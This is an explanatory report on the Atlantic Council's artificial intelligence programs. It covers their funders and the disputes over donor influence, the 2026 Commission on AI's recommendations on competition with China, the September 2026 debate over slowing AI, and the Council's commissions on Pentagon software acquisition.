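# The Atlantic Council's work on artificial intelligence

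## The Atlantic Council, its AI programs and its funders

The Atlantic Council is a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, DC. Its sixteen programs and centers publish research, host officials and executives, and run training courses. Several now work on artificial intelligence, writing about competition with China, military AI, rules for AI companies, cybersecurity and online manipulation. Disputes over this work concern whether the United States should race ahead in AI or slow down, whether donors shape what the Council publishes, whether its advice changes policy, and whether its research on disinformation led to censorship.

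### From the Berlin crisis to AI

On July 24, 1961, weeks before the Berlin Wall went up, Secretary of State Dean Rusk gathered members of several groups that promoted ties between the United States and Europe and urged them to create one organization, which became the Atlantic Council. They included two former secretaries of state, Dean Acheson and Christian Herter. Rogers and Kempe, the Council's chairman and president, write in their anniversary essay, *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, that the Kennedy administration needed a single independent voice to build support for the alliance. The Council's charter makes it independent of both the U.S. government and NATO, but the State and Defense Departments were among its largest donors in 2025.

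For decades the Atlantic Council's staff mostly published policy papers, polled Americans and Europeans on cooperation, and brought leaders together for informal talks. Frederick Kempe became president in 2007 after more than twenty-five years at the Wall Street Journal, and the Council's *Frederick Kempe* page credits him with its growth through new regional and topical centers. Some of these centers began with a gift from one person. The philanthropist Adrienne Arsht gave $5 million for a Latin America center in 2013, and the Lebanese businessman Bahaa Hariri paid to start a Middle East center. Tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc* show revenue of $8.0 million in 2010 and $69.9 million in 2024.

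The Atlantic Council also added its technology work one center at a time. Its 2014 tax filing already lists a director of "Cyber Statecraft". The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence operations, followed in 2016, and the GeoTech Center in 2020. The Council kept its founding mission as it added these programs. When it relaunched its technology commission in 2025 with AI as the subject, it said the main goal was to enable the United States, with allies and partners, to lead.

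### Who does what

Graham Brookie runs the five Technology Programs and coordinates technology work across the rest of the Council. He served in the Obama White House and on the National Security Council staff before joining in 2017, according to DFRLab's *Graham Brookie* page. Besides DFRLab, which has more than three dozen staff in seventeen countries, his group consists of:

- the GeoTech Center, which covers AI policy and geopolitics and ran the Commission on AI, a panel on US competitiveness that reported on June 1, 2026;
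- the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which studies cybersecurity and runs Cyber 9/12, a competition that trained 670 students in 2025;
- the Democracy + Tech Initiative, a policy practice that began in 2019 and deals with how digital technologies are designed, funded and governed;
- the Capacity Building Initiative, the newest of the five.

The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, which is outside Brookie's group, handles most of the Council's work on military AI. It does so through Forward Defense, a program on US military power that also houses the Council's defense commissions. The Global China Hub tracks Beijing's actions abroad, and in 2025 it took a Council delegation to China to assess the country's latest technology. The Global Energy Center works on energy supply, now including power for data centers. It also hosts the annual Global Energy Forum, which met in Abu Dhabi until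 the Council moved it to Washington in 2025. The Middle East programs, centered on the Rafik Hariri Center, cover the Gulf states' AI deals as part of their regional work.

David Bray, a former chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission, was the GeoTech Center's first director. The center's first commission, which reported in 2021, covered AI along with data security, supply chains, health and space. In autumn 2026 the center was still publishing on a range of subjects, including satellite launches, electrification and AI agents.

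Its AI Connect program had a narrower purpose, which was to help low- and middle-income countries take part in international discussions on the responsible use of AI. According to the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy partnered with the GeoTech Center to carry out the program under a large grant. Julian Mueller-Kaler, who conceived and led it, sought to build a community of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups around the AI recommendations of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The department had a clear interest in funding the program because it wanted more countries to join discussions that its allies had started.

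### What counts as a Council position

Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Atlantic Council takes no positions on particular matters, and every publication represents only its authors' views. In practice, some publications carry much more weight than others, and press coverage that reports what "the Atlantic Council" thinks tends to obscure the difference.

The Atlantic Council's commission reports carry the most weight. The Council convenes executives, former officials and experts as commissioners, and they endorse a text written by its staff and fellows. This gives the recommendations broader political backing than any single analyst could, but because many prominent people must accept the text, it is also likely to leave out points that would have divided them. Issue briefs rest on the research of one or two named staff members or fellows. Signed commentaries are shorter,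 quicker to produce, and represent only the writer's views.

The Atlantic Council publishes reports, issue briefs and commentaries together on its *GeoTech Cues & Analyses* page. The Commission on AI's report appeared there on June 1, 2026, along with an issue brief by Ryan Pan on allies and another by Joseph Webster and Frank Willey on energy. In a July commentary, Ivan Ferrari argued that Western controls on data centers do not reach AI models people run on a laptop, so the West should compete on open models. In a September commentary, Pan and Evi Fuelle called for a national system to test and evaluate AI. Because Pan's issue brief and commentary appear on the same page, a reader could easily take them for the same kind of document.

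### Where the money comes from

Gifts and grants supplied almost all of the Council's $69.9 million revenue in 2024, while investments brought in less than $1 million. The Council spent over $7 million more than its income in both 2022 and 2023, then had a surplus of $1.5 million in 2024. It has to raise nearly its whole budget again each year, which gives it a reason to care whether donors renew. The audit for 2024 also found a material weakness in internal controls, a bookkeeping problem that could let errors or breaches of grant rules go uncorrected but has no bearing on who influences the research.

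The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists eleven donors that gave $1 million or more in 2025. They include the Rockefeller Foundation, the research contractor MITRE, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is one of the biggest funders of AI safety work. The State and Defense Departments and the Embassy of the United Arab Emirates are also on the list, along with the Swiss security-ink maker SICPA and the Ukrainian holding company System Capital Management. The remaining three entries are Arsht, Rogers with Goldman Sachs, and Michael Fisch with his American Securities Foundation. Rogers chairs the Council's board, and Arsht is its executive vice chair.

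The table lists selected donors with an evident stake in AI, defense or foreign policy. The donation bands are the Council's own.

| Gift in 2025 | Foreign governments and state companies | Defense contractors | AI, chip and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | United Arab Emirates | MITRE | |
| $500,000–$999,999 | United Kingdom, Norway | Saab | Amazon Web Services |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, Sweden, Taiwan | Airbus, General Atomics, Northrop Grumman | Google |
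| $100,000–$249,999 | Aramco, Canada, Denmark, Spain | Lockheed Martin, RTX, Booz Allen Hamilton | Amazon.com, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Snowflake |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Palantir, Thales, Kratos, Saronic | Nvidia, Primer AI, Applied Intuition |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list under its own name. The bands for Amazon (both entries), Google, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Snowflake and Nvidia add up to between $1.3 million and about $2.9 million, equal to roughly 2 to 4 percent of the Atlantic Council's 2024 revenue. Meta is in a much lower band than in the Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024), where it was in the top one. As Facebook, it had been an important early funder of DFRLab.

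The same arithmetic gives at least $1.51 million for the Emirates in 2025, counting the embassy, the two state companies in the table and Masdar, a state-backed renewable energy firm further down the list. There is no upper figure because the top band has no ceiling. Inkstick's *think tanks under the foreign influence* cites a count by the Center for International Policy, a research group critical of foreign lobbying, of $4 million or more in Emirati gifts to the Council between 2014 and 2018.

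### How outsiders have counted

The New York Times brought wide attention to foreign funding of think tanks in 2014. Using the institutions' own disclosures and government records, its reporters found that more than twenty-five governments had given money to the Council since 2008. That count shows how widely the Council raised money abroad but not how much any one country mattered, since a small grant from Norway and a large one from the Emirates each add one to the total.

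The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes what it regards as an overly militarized US foreign policy, later published dollar totals in *Big Ideas and Big Money*. Its researchers added up the donations in think tanks' published donor lists for 2019 to 2023, using the bottom of the range wherever a list gave only a range. The Council ranked first among the fifty think tanks on both of the paper's main measures, with $20.8 million from foreign governments and $10.2 million from Pentagon contractors. The Council's revenue over those five years was about $267 million, according to tax filings. On this low-end count, foreign governments supplied about 7.8 percent of it and contractors about 3.8 percent.

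In the tracker, "foreign government" includes state-owned companies, NATO and the United Nations, but not private foreign firms or individuals, so Bahaa Hariri's gifts do not count. "Pentagon contractor" means the hundred largest defense companies by revenue plus nine others, including the consultancy McKinsey and the drugmaker Merck. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) announced an update for 2024 that again put the Council first in contractor money, at $2.53 million. The same release gives $3.1 million from the Emirates, but that is the total for all the think tanks in the tracker.

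### The case against, and the reply

The critics' argument goes in steps. Donors have interests: Northrop Grumman sells weapons, Nvidia sells chips, and the Emirates want American arms and technology. The Council advises Washington on defense budgets, on export controls and on Gulf policy, which bear directly on those interests. And a reader who comes across the advice in an op-ed or a congressional hearing usually can't see the connection. None of this requires a bribe. In Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, the tracker's creators reason that a think tank too critical of its donors risks losing them, and analysts know it. (Responsible Statecraft is the Quincy Institute's magazine.)

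The best evidence for that mechanism comes from outside the Council, in interviews that Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas conducted with dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers who worked on nuclear policy. According to the Quincy Institute, interviewees described self-censorship, and one grant manager said a recipient knows that being "very disloyal" could lose it the next grant. Egeland and Pelopidas also argue that generous funders affect which questions get asked. This seems the more plausible worry for AI, where the choice between studying how to win a race and studying how to slow one may shape much of what a paper concludes.

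There is less evidence about the Council itself, and it is mixed. Leaked emails showed that the Council let the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, comment on a draft report about US policy toward Iran. Barry Pavel, who headed the Scowcroft Center at the time, said the center passed such comments on to authors and that other donors had also reviewed the draft. Otaiba's access was privileged but had little effect on the report, as the author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept the main argument.

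Michele Dunne, the founding head of the Hariri Center, called the 2013 removal of Egypt's president a military coup and urged Washington to suspend military aid. Hariri complained to the Council, and Dunne resigned four months later. Kempe denied having acted on Hariri's behalf. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the complaint led to her resignation.

In 2019, however, Council members criticized Hungarian officials in Budapest for limiting discussion of the state of Hungary's democracy. The Hungary Foundation, which had received money from Viktor Orbán's government, canceled its joint project with the Council, and in 2020 the Council returned a grant and ended the relationship.

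The clearest lapse was a column Kempe published on January 14, 2023, praising Sultan Al Jaber, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, as the right person to lead that year's UN climate summit. The column did not disclose that the company sponsored the Council's Global Energy Forum, as did Masdar, which Al Jaber chaired. Responsible Statecraft's *DC think tank addresses undisclosed conflicts of interest* (2023) reported that the Council added a note to its own version two days later. CNBC, which had also run the column, told its readers that it had not known of the "obvious conflict of interest". A Council spokesman replied that the sponsorship had been public all along, on the website, in the annual report and on signs at the event, and that the Council corrects its mistakes.

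Both sides had a point. The information was public, and it was missing from the one page where a reader needed it.

The Atlantic Council's general defense is that it controls its content. Donors must agree that it keeps intellectual independence and control over anything they help fund, and it puts that condition in a written acceptance letter for every gift of $250 or more. Money from foreign governments goes through a further review, under a process that a board committee approved, and those donors must accept public acknowledgment. The Council also has an incentive to protect its credibility. Kempe told The New York Times in 2014, "Our currency is our credibility." The Council says its diversified donor base protects that credibility, and the percentages above partly support this, since no single company or foreign government appears to dominate the budget.

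A contract clause of this kind stops a donor from rewriting a report, but an analyst may still avoid a subject, and outsiders can't easily detect that. Responsible Statecraft (2021) asked the Council for staff writing critical of the Emirates' illicit influence efforts and got no answer. The lack of a reply is weak evidence, but the question was a good one, and the Council could settle it by listing any such writing.

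The donor list gives ranges instead of exact sums, does not show which programs the gifts went to, and leaves some donors unnamed. Eight anonymous donors gave $10,000 or more in 2025. Their gifts total at least $1.86 million, more than the combined minimum for the seven technology companies. The Council says it makes exceptions to its rule against anonymous gifts only for individuals.

On November 12, 2026, the Atlantic Council published two articles on the alleged Nvidia espionage incident. Its honor roll lists a gift from Nvidia of between $50,000 and $99,999 the year before, but doesn't show whether the money went to the authors' programs or whether the articles would have been different without it. The Quincy Institute concedes that its own data don't imply causation, because donors may simply pick scholars who already agree with them. To find out whether a gift changes what scholars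 write, someone would have to compare the same authors' work before and after it, or compare their work with that of analysts elsewhere who cover the same subject without the donor's money.

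## US leadership, competition with China and rules for AI

*US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of the Atlantic Council's Commission on AI, makes the fullest case for American leadership to come out of these programs. The Commission wants the United States to stay ahead of China and argues that building the best models won't be enough. The Commission says the country also has to power those models, train people to work with them, agree on rules, persuade its citizens to use them and bring its allies along.

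### Who sat on the Commission

Ron Ash of Accenture Federal Services and Kemba Walden of the Paladin Institute chaired the panel, which worked from October 2025 to June 2026. Thirteen of its nineteen other members came from technology or industrial companies. These included the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the AI developer Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all run large data centers. Three more members, including Kempe and Brookie, came from the Council. The Mozilla Foundation was the only outside nonprofit represented among the nineteen. The list includes nobody from a university or a labor union, although the introduction describes a gathering of leaders from government, industry and academia. Two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, served as honorary co-chairs.

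The Atlantic Council warns readers on its page *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence* not to assume that every commissioner endorses the findings, so readers can't tell which recommendations Nvidia or Anthropic wanted and which they only tolerated.

The new Commission focused on AI, a narrower subject than that of the GeoTech Center's 2021 panel, the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, but it looked more widely at everything AI depends on. Like the earlier panel, it was interested in training workers through community colleges and technical education.

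### Six domains and the weakest link

The Commission divides American competitiveness into six domains and proposes remedies in each.

| Domain | A weakness the Commission found | A remedy it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal AI research funding stuck at about $3.3 billion a year | Double non-defense funding each year until it reaches $32 billion |
| Talent | Visa rules that drive foreign researchers away | A new visa for AI experts |
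| Governance | Diverging state laws and no federal statute | Federal standards, some of them mandatory |
| Supply chain | Dependence on a handful of chipmakers, above all Taiwan's TSMC | Incentives for US chip packaging, plus "calibrated" export controls |
| Energy | An aging grid and slow construction | Faster permits and new transmission lines |
| Allies and partners | Foreign governments' fear of depending on American technology | An AI stack built jointly with allies |

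(An AI stack is the set of layers an AI system needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications.)

Brookie and Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Technology Programs, who wrote the Atlantic Council report's chapter on overall findings, argue that the weakest domain limits progress in the others. A better chip, for instance, sits idle if the data center can't get electricity, and a finished model earns little if hospitals and factories have nobody who knows how to use it. Governments should therefore work on all six domains at once, since putting more money into a country's strongest domain would achieve less than it seems to.

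The National AI Research Resource is a federal program that gives academics access to computing power they can't afford. A task force set up by Congress recommended $2.6 billion for it over six years, but it has been getting about $30 million a year, roughly 7 percent of the recommended annual average.

The gap is starker in energy, where Joseph Webster and Frank Willey's chapter reports that China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States added 55. They expect solar, natural gas, onshore wind and batteries to supply nearly all American growth over the next five years, and they want data centers to pay in full for any infrastructure that serves only them. This gap is a problem for the weakest-link argument, because the Commission says the United States still has the largest share of the world's computing power and the most capable models. A strong domain can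 evidently make up for a weak one, at least for a while. The argument works better as a forecast. Webster and Willey note that planned US computing capacity for 2030 is thirty times the mid-2025 level, and a grid that meets demand today could fail under that load.

The Commission also never says which domain is the weakest. If one bottleneck holds back everything else, a president or a congressional committee would want to know that first. But a ranking would be divisive, and commission reports tend to leave out divisive points.

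### Trust, adoption and the scorecard

Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles argue that the United States cannot compete in AI without public trust. They cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which 38 percent of Americans said AI products excited them, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 60 percent of Americans said they distrusted AI somewhat or fully. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles reason that a public that associates AI with lost jobs, harm to children and higher electricity bills will resist it, and that in a democracy this resistance can slow the whole effort to compete.

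The Commission considers adopting AI as important as inventing it. China's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through 70 percent of the economy by 2027. According to US Census data, 38 percent of businesses in the information sector use AI, compared with 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation.

The polling supports a narrower claim than the Commission makes. American companies built the world's leading models while most Americans were unexcited about them, so low enthusiasm doesn't prevent invention. It may slow adoption, but the Census figures suggest other causes as well, because manufacturers and software firms operate amid the same national mood and their rates of AI use differ by a factor of three.

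DeBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan write that Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2 to 30 percent of "global AI use" during 2025. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. The data show a real and fast rise among those developers, but they don't measure the world's AI use because they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

The Commission proposes a national scorecard to track all this. In the proposal, Joseph Bonivel, Will LaRivee and others complain that the necessary data already exist but sit in separate agencies and surveys that use different definitions. They would separate early warnings from later results. Early warnings include growing delays in connecting new power projects to the grid and a shortage of shared computing for researchers. Later results include productivity gains and public backlash, which appear when it is harder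 to change course.

The Commission's scorecard is a sensible idea, though less novel than the Commission suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had published a framework for judging US competitiveness a month earlier, in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The scorecard would go further by updating its figures continuously, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the indicators disagree, for example when models improve and trust falls.

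### Chips, and what donors might have changed

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, to hold back Chinese AI. In early 2026 it loosened them by approving licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Commission's membership is most open to question on export controls, because Nvidia and AMD both had a seat and Nvidia is also a Council donor.

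Two chapters of the Atlantic Council report raise opposing concerns about chip exports. In the supply-chain chapter, Sara Ann Brackett calls export controls critical to the US advantage in computing, but asks officials to calibrate them to constrain adversaries "without undermining the commercial viability of US companies" or alienating allies. In the energy chapter, Webster and Willey warn about selling chips to adversaries. They argue that chips are the largest single cost of a data center, so if these exports push up the price, American cloud companies can afford fewer data centers and less of the new energy equipment that would go with them.

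Donor interests are not a useful explanation for the report's wording, because every sentence in it could be read as serving some donor. Brackett's wording could be read as a favor to Nvidia and AMD, but the other passage runs against both companies. That passage could be read as a favor to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which buy chips in huge quantities and benefit when fewer go abroad. Those four companies also sat on the Commission, and each gave the Council more than Nvidia did in 2025.

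The difference could have ordinary explanations. Different people wrote the two chapters, and deBlanc-Knowles, Brookie and Raul Brens, who edited the whole report, let both stand. People with no stake in Nvidia also commonly raise concerns about chipmakers' revenue, since lost sales mean less money for research and a protected market for Chinese rivals. A draft marked with a commissioner's changes would show influence, much as leaked emails showed what the Emirati ambassador had asked for in the Council's Iran report, but no such draft is public.

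The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes nearly the opposite complaint, describing Washington think tanks as "uncritical supporters" of American policy against Chinese AI. Brackett's chapter doesn't fit that description well. She writes that the controls have slowed China without crippling it, and points to smuggling, patchy enforcement and the growth of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

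The Gulf gets much less attention. In the closing chapter, Brookie, Matt Petit and Pan cite the United Arab Emirates as a country that has "carefully balanced" its trade with Washington and Beijing to gain an edge in AI. They don't mention that the Emirates are among the Council's largest donors, and a short disclosure would have helped. The acknowledgments refer to the intellectual independence policy but name no donors. This is a smaller lapse than Kempe's column on Al Jaber because it involves one sentence in a fifty-page report, but the three writers treat the balancing as shrewd and never ask whether it could give China access to American chips, which is the usual worry about AI deals in the Gulf.

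### Rules at home and abroad

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Federal agencies rely on existing powers and White House guidance, while states write their own rules. In the governance chapter of the Atlantic Council report, Coley Felt and Pan call for a federal framework that sorts AI uses by risk, requires transparency and provides for reporting system failures. It would also cover data and government purchasing.

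Felt and Pan are more cautious about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 raised that possibility for state AI laws that the White House regards as barriers to innovation. Felt and Pan agree that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, but they warn that badly designed preemption could remove protections for civil rights and public safety. If Washington cancels state rules before it has passed its own, there may be no rules for a time. The warning is notable because the panel includes so many technology companies, which generally find one national standard easier to follow than fifty.

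Felt and Pan's proposal asks for "mandatory and voluntary standards" but doesn't say which items would be mandatory, though most of the fight between companies and regulators is over that question. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in collaboration with their developers. A voluntary standard could amount to little more than continuing these evaluations.

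Felt and Pan call the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan a positive step that lacks the force of law. Trisha Ray, who wrote the talent chapter, is more critical. She writes that the plan makes AI dominance a national goal while the workforce policies supporting that goal are "relatively weak". She singles out the $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, because it falls hardest on start-ups.

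Mark Scott and Pan see Europe moving closer to Washington. EU officials have proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, their main AI law, and governments that once focused on regulation now want growth. Scott and Pan urged American officials to work with allies on shared standards as the August 2026 start date for the act's rules on high-risk systems approached. They also doubt that allies will accept a wholly American AI stack. Some Europeans fear that Washington could switch it off during a diplomatic dispute, a concern Scott and Pan call reasonable.

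Brookie, Petit and Pan apply similar thinking to global governance. China offers poorer countries digital infrastructure and open models, and presents both as ways to gain independence. The three authors want the United States to compete for those countries inside the United Nations and standards bodies instead of withdrawing from them.

Scott and Pan recommend uniting allies against Chinese influence and cite as a model the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which fifty-nine states signed under American leadership. But the United States negotiated that treaty with the Soviet Union, its main rival, because each side feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than it hoped to gain from it. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for an AI agreement with China than for an alliance against it.

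### Racing or slowing down

The idea of such a deal became a political issue in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that acting on the agreement would be harder.

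None of the recommendations the Commission published three months earlier calls for a slowdown. An Anthropic executive was among the commissioners. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles base their case for an American lead on cybersecurity. New models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, they write, so a lead gives the government, companies and allies time to strengthen their defenses before an adversary has the same tools. They warn that the result could be catastrophic if an adversary got there first. The Atlantic Council essay *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* argues more broadly that whoever leads will determine whether authoritarian or democratic values shape the rules for everything from online commerce to autonomous weapons. It concludes that the United States must run this race.

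The cybersecurity argument is serious, but it depends on defenders using the time that a lead gives them and on the leader not creating the danger sooner than anyone else would have. The Commission itself reports that Washington has weakened its own cybersecurity institutions. The co-chairs also single out Mythos, which Anthropic built in the United States, for changing the global security landscape. Racing makes sense if Chinese labs would soon have built a comparable model anyway. If they were well behind, a slower American pace would have given defenders more time.

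Officials in Washington mostly favored competing with China over a moratorium on AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give China an advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs held accountable for what they make, but said it was important to stay ahead.

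*What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gathered reactions from the Council's experts within two days. On September 14, Kempe followed with a column, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), in which he wrote that the threat of frontier AI had to top the agenda when the two presidents met later that month. This was a change of emphasis from when the Commission began work, when he had told the Council that the Commission's mission was to deliver strategies "to secure US leadership". He still called it a race, and in a Council column in May he had written that Washington and Beijing do not trust each other. Another Council piece published on September 14, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), added in its headline that the two presidents should not be counted out either.

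Others were less hopeful. Experts quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, expected no slowdown deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, pointed to the companies' competing incentives. Chinese state media were hostile from the start. Global Times accused the American companies of protecting their market position, and noted that they were still adding computing power and preparing to go public. The outlet speaks for a government with its own interest in the race, but its reaction is useful evidence of how Beijing might receive an American proposal to slow down.

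Yang (2026) reported in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the summit ended on September 25 with a two-month extension of the trade truce. Advocates of cooperation want both countries to see AI risk as Yang does, as a pathogen that can spread to the country that released it rather than a missile that threatens the country it is aimed at. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, had made a similar case before the summit. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that backs limits on AI.

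Other critics think a race is the wrong way to picture the competition. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, disputes that either country can achieve true dominance. Critics writing in Lawfare go further and argue that an AI arms race has no finish line short of a preemptive attack on a peaceful competitor. That is a good reply to politicians who talk of "winning", but a weaker one to the Commission, which wants a lasting lead and itself warns against treating AI as a sprint. A country can benefit from being six months ahead in cyber defense, for example, even if the competition has no end point.

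Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* raises a more awkward possibility for the Council, that the idea of a race rests on misconceptions about China's aims. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan supply some of the evidence. They describe Beijing as concentrating on using existing AI across its economy, while American efforts have centered on artificial general intelligence and next-generation models. If they are right, the United States could be racing toward a goal that China has not made its priority, which would weaken the argument that the United States must not slow down.

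Supporters of the race usually answer that China would continue even if the United States slowed down. Johnson's case against a moratorium depends on that prediction, which is untested because the United States has not yet slowed down.

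## Military AI, cybersecurity and influence on US policy

Since 2022, the Scowcroft Center's Forward Defense program has run two commissions on the Pentagon's problems with buying software and getting it into ships, aircraft and headquarters. A lead in AI models does little for the US military if the Pentagon can't do both. The Pentagon has since rewritten many of the rules the commissions criticized, so their work is a good test of whether the Council's advice changes policy.

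### Why slow buying counts as a military weakness

The Pentagon's buying rules date from when it paid for more research than anyone else in the world. McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues wrote in *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024) that by 2020 the federal share of American research spending had fallen below 20 percent, and private companies were driving many of the most important technologies. Those companies update their software constantly, but the Pentagon often delivers systems that meet requirements it wrote more than a decade earlier.

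McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) took the argument further in *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*. They wrote that if war came this decade, American forces would fight mainly with the equipment they already have, and most upgrades to it would come from software. Software-defined warfare means building and updating military capability mainly through software, on hardware that stays in service. They added that China's industrial policy and its focus on AI and cloud computing had let Beijing advance rapidly. On this view, the United States can lose an advantage in battle if a rule delays a software update.

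The claim about China is the weakest part of the argument, because McNamara and her co-authors never compare how long the two militaries take to field similar software. The evidence of American delay is stronger. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had fewer major weapons programs in 2022 than in 2020, but that their total cost had risen and their planned delivery times had slipped again. It also found that these problems had persisted despite recent reforms, which suggests that further reforms may not fix them either.

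Forward Defense has continued to raise this concern since both commissions ended. In March 2026, Nic Adams wrote in an Atlantic Council article that the Iran conflict showed why the Pentagon must quickly field cheaper technologies alongside its most sophisticated ones.

### Who sat on the commissions

Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, and Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, chaired the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption. Its other members were mostly retired commanders, former officials and investors, joined by eight "industry commissioners" from firms such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. The staff interviewed more than seventy people in the Pentagon, industry and Congress. According to MeriTalk (2024), the commission published its ten recommendations in April 2023 and added eight case studies to the final report in January 2024. All eight describe successes,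 so they can't show how often the same methods fail.

Esper also chaired the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare, with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary, and Mung Chiang, the president of Purdue University. The commission made nine recommendations in March 2025, again after more than seventy interviews. One former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center served as a commissioner and another as an adviser.

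Twenty of the software commission's twenty-one industry commissioners worked for companies that sponsored it, including Lockheed Martin, Scale AI, Helsing and Saab. The software report lists the sponsors and states that the analysis is the authors' own and that members took part in a personal capacity.

### How a software update gets stuck

Congress gives the Pentagon money in separate accounts, and Pentagon regulations determine which account can pay for a given piece of software. McNamara and colleagues quote the rules at length. In simplified form, they work like this:

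| What the Pentagon is paying for | Account |
|---|---|
| A complete system costing $250,000 or more | Procurement |
| Software with an annual fee | Research and development, or operations and maintenance |
| A new release without significant performance improvements or extensive testing | Operations and maintenance |
| A commercial product that needs engineering and testing to perform as required | Research and development |
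| An unmodified commercial product | Procurement, or operations and maintenance |

Suppose a weapon system can't detect a new type of enemy drone and a software release would fix the problem. If the release significantly improves performance, officials may decide that it counts as development, but the command using the weapon has only operations and maintenance money. Officials can spend months or years arguing about which account to use. If the program didn't request the right money years earlier, it has to ask Congress to move funds or settle for a worse plan. The software commission wanted any money appropriated for a capability to be available for any software work on it.

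The change would also make it harder for Congress to see whether the Pentagon was maintaining a system or quietly building something new, though lawmakers would still know how much money the system had received. The software commission treats the accounts almost entirely as an obstacle and says little about why legislators might value them.

Slow updates are a cybersecurity problem too, because a known weakness stays open until someone pays for, tests and installs the repair. The software commission set a target of fixing critical vulnerabilities in less than one day on average. It also wanted the Pentagon to recruit fifty to one hundred experienced software engineers to advise the people buying software. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on a related shortage of skilled people through Cyber 9/12, in which student teams advise leaders on responding to a fictional cyberattack.

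The US military often doesn't test the links between its own systems until a large exercise, and working with allies adds more systems to connect. A NATO Innovation Fund official sat on the software commission, and a fellow of the Council's Transatlantic Security Initiative advised it. The commission proposed sharing technical standards early and meeting allies every quarter to discuss software needs. It called allies essential, but none of its nine recommendations is mainly about them.

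### What happened to the recommendations

The innovation commission reported that the Pentagon or Congress had implemented six of its ten recommendations "fully or in part" by November 2023. That count was generous, because many of the actions listed were only provisions in House or Senate drafts of the unfinished 2024 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The list also included a congressional hearing and an industry letter. An October 2024 update from the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024) labels two of the draft provisions "Not in final bill".

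In its *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption tracker* (2024), the Council says only that many government actions are "consistent with" the commission's recommendations. Three examples show why this is safer than saying the recommendations caused those actions.

The Pentagon manages hundreds of programs separately. The innovation commission wanted five acquisition offices to run related programs as portfolios, so that a manager could move money from a lower priority to a more urgent one. The clearest sign of direct influence came in September 2023, when the acquisition chief of the Navy made the service's Integrated Warfare Systems office a pilot for this approach and, by the commission's account, cited the commission.

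Wider change followed on November 7, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda that reshaped how the Pentagon buys weapons, according to the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published by the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon, created "portfolio acquisition executives" with authority to move money. The Navy announced such an executive for mission systems on May 11, 2026, in NAVWAR's *Department of the Navy Launches PAE Mission Systems to Accelerate Warfighting Capability* (2026). The Navy lists the former pilot office among the organizations involved.

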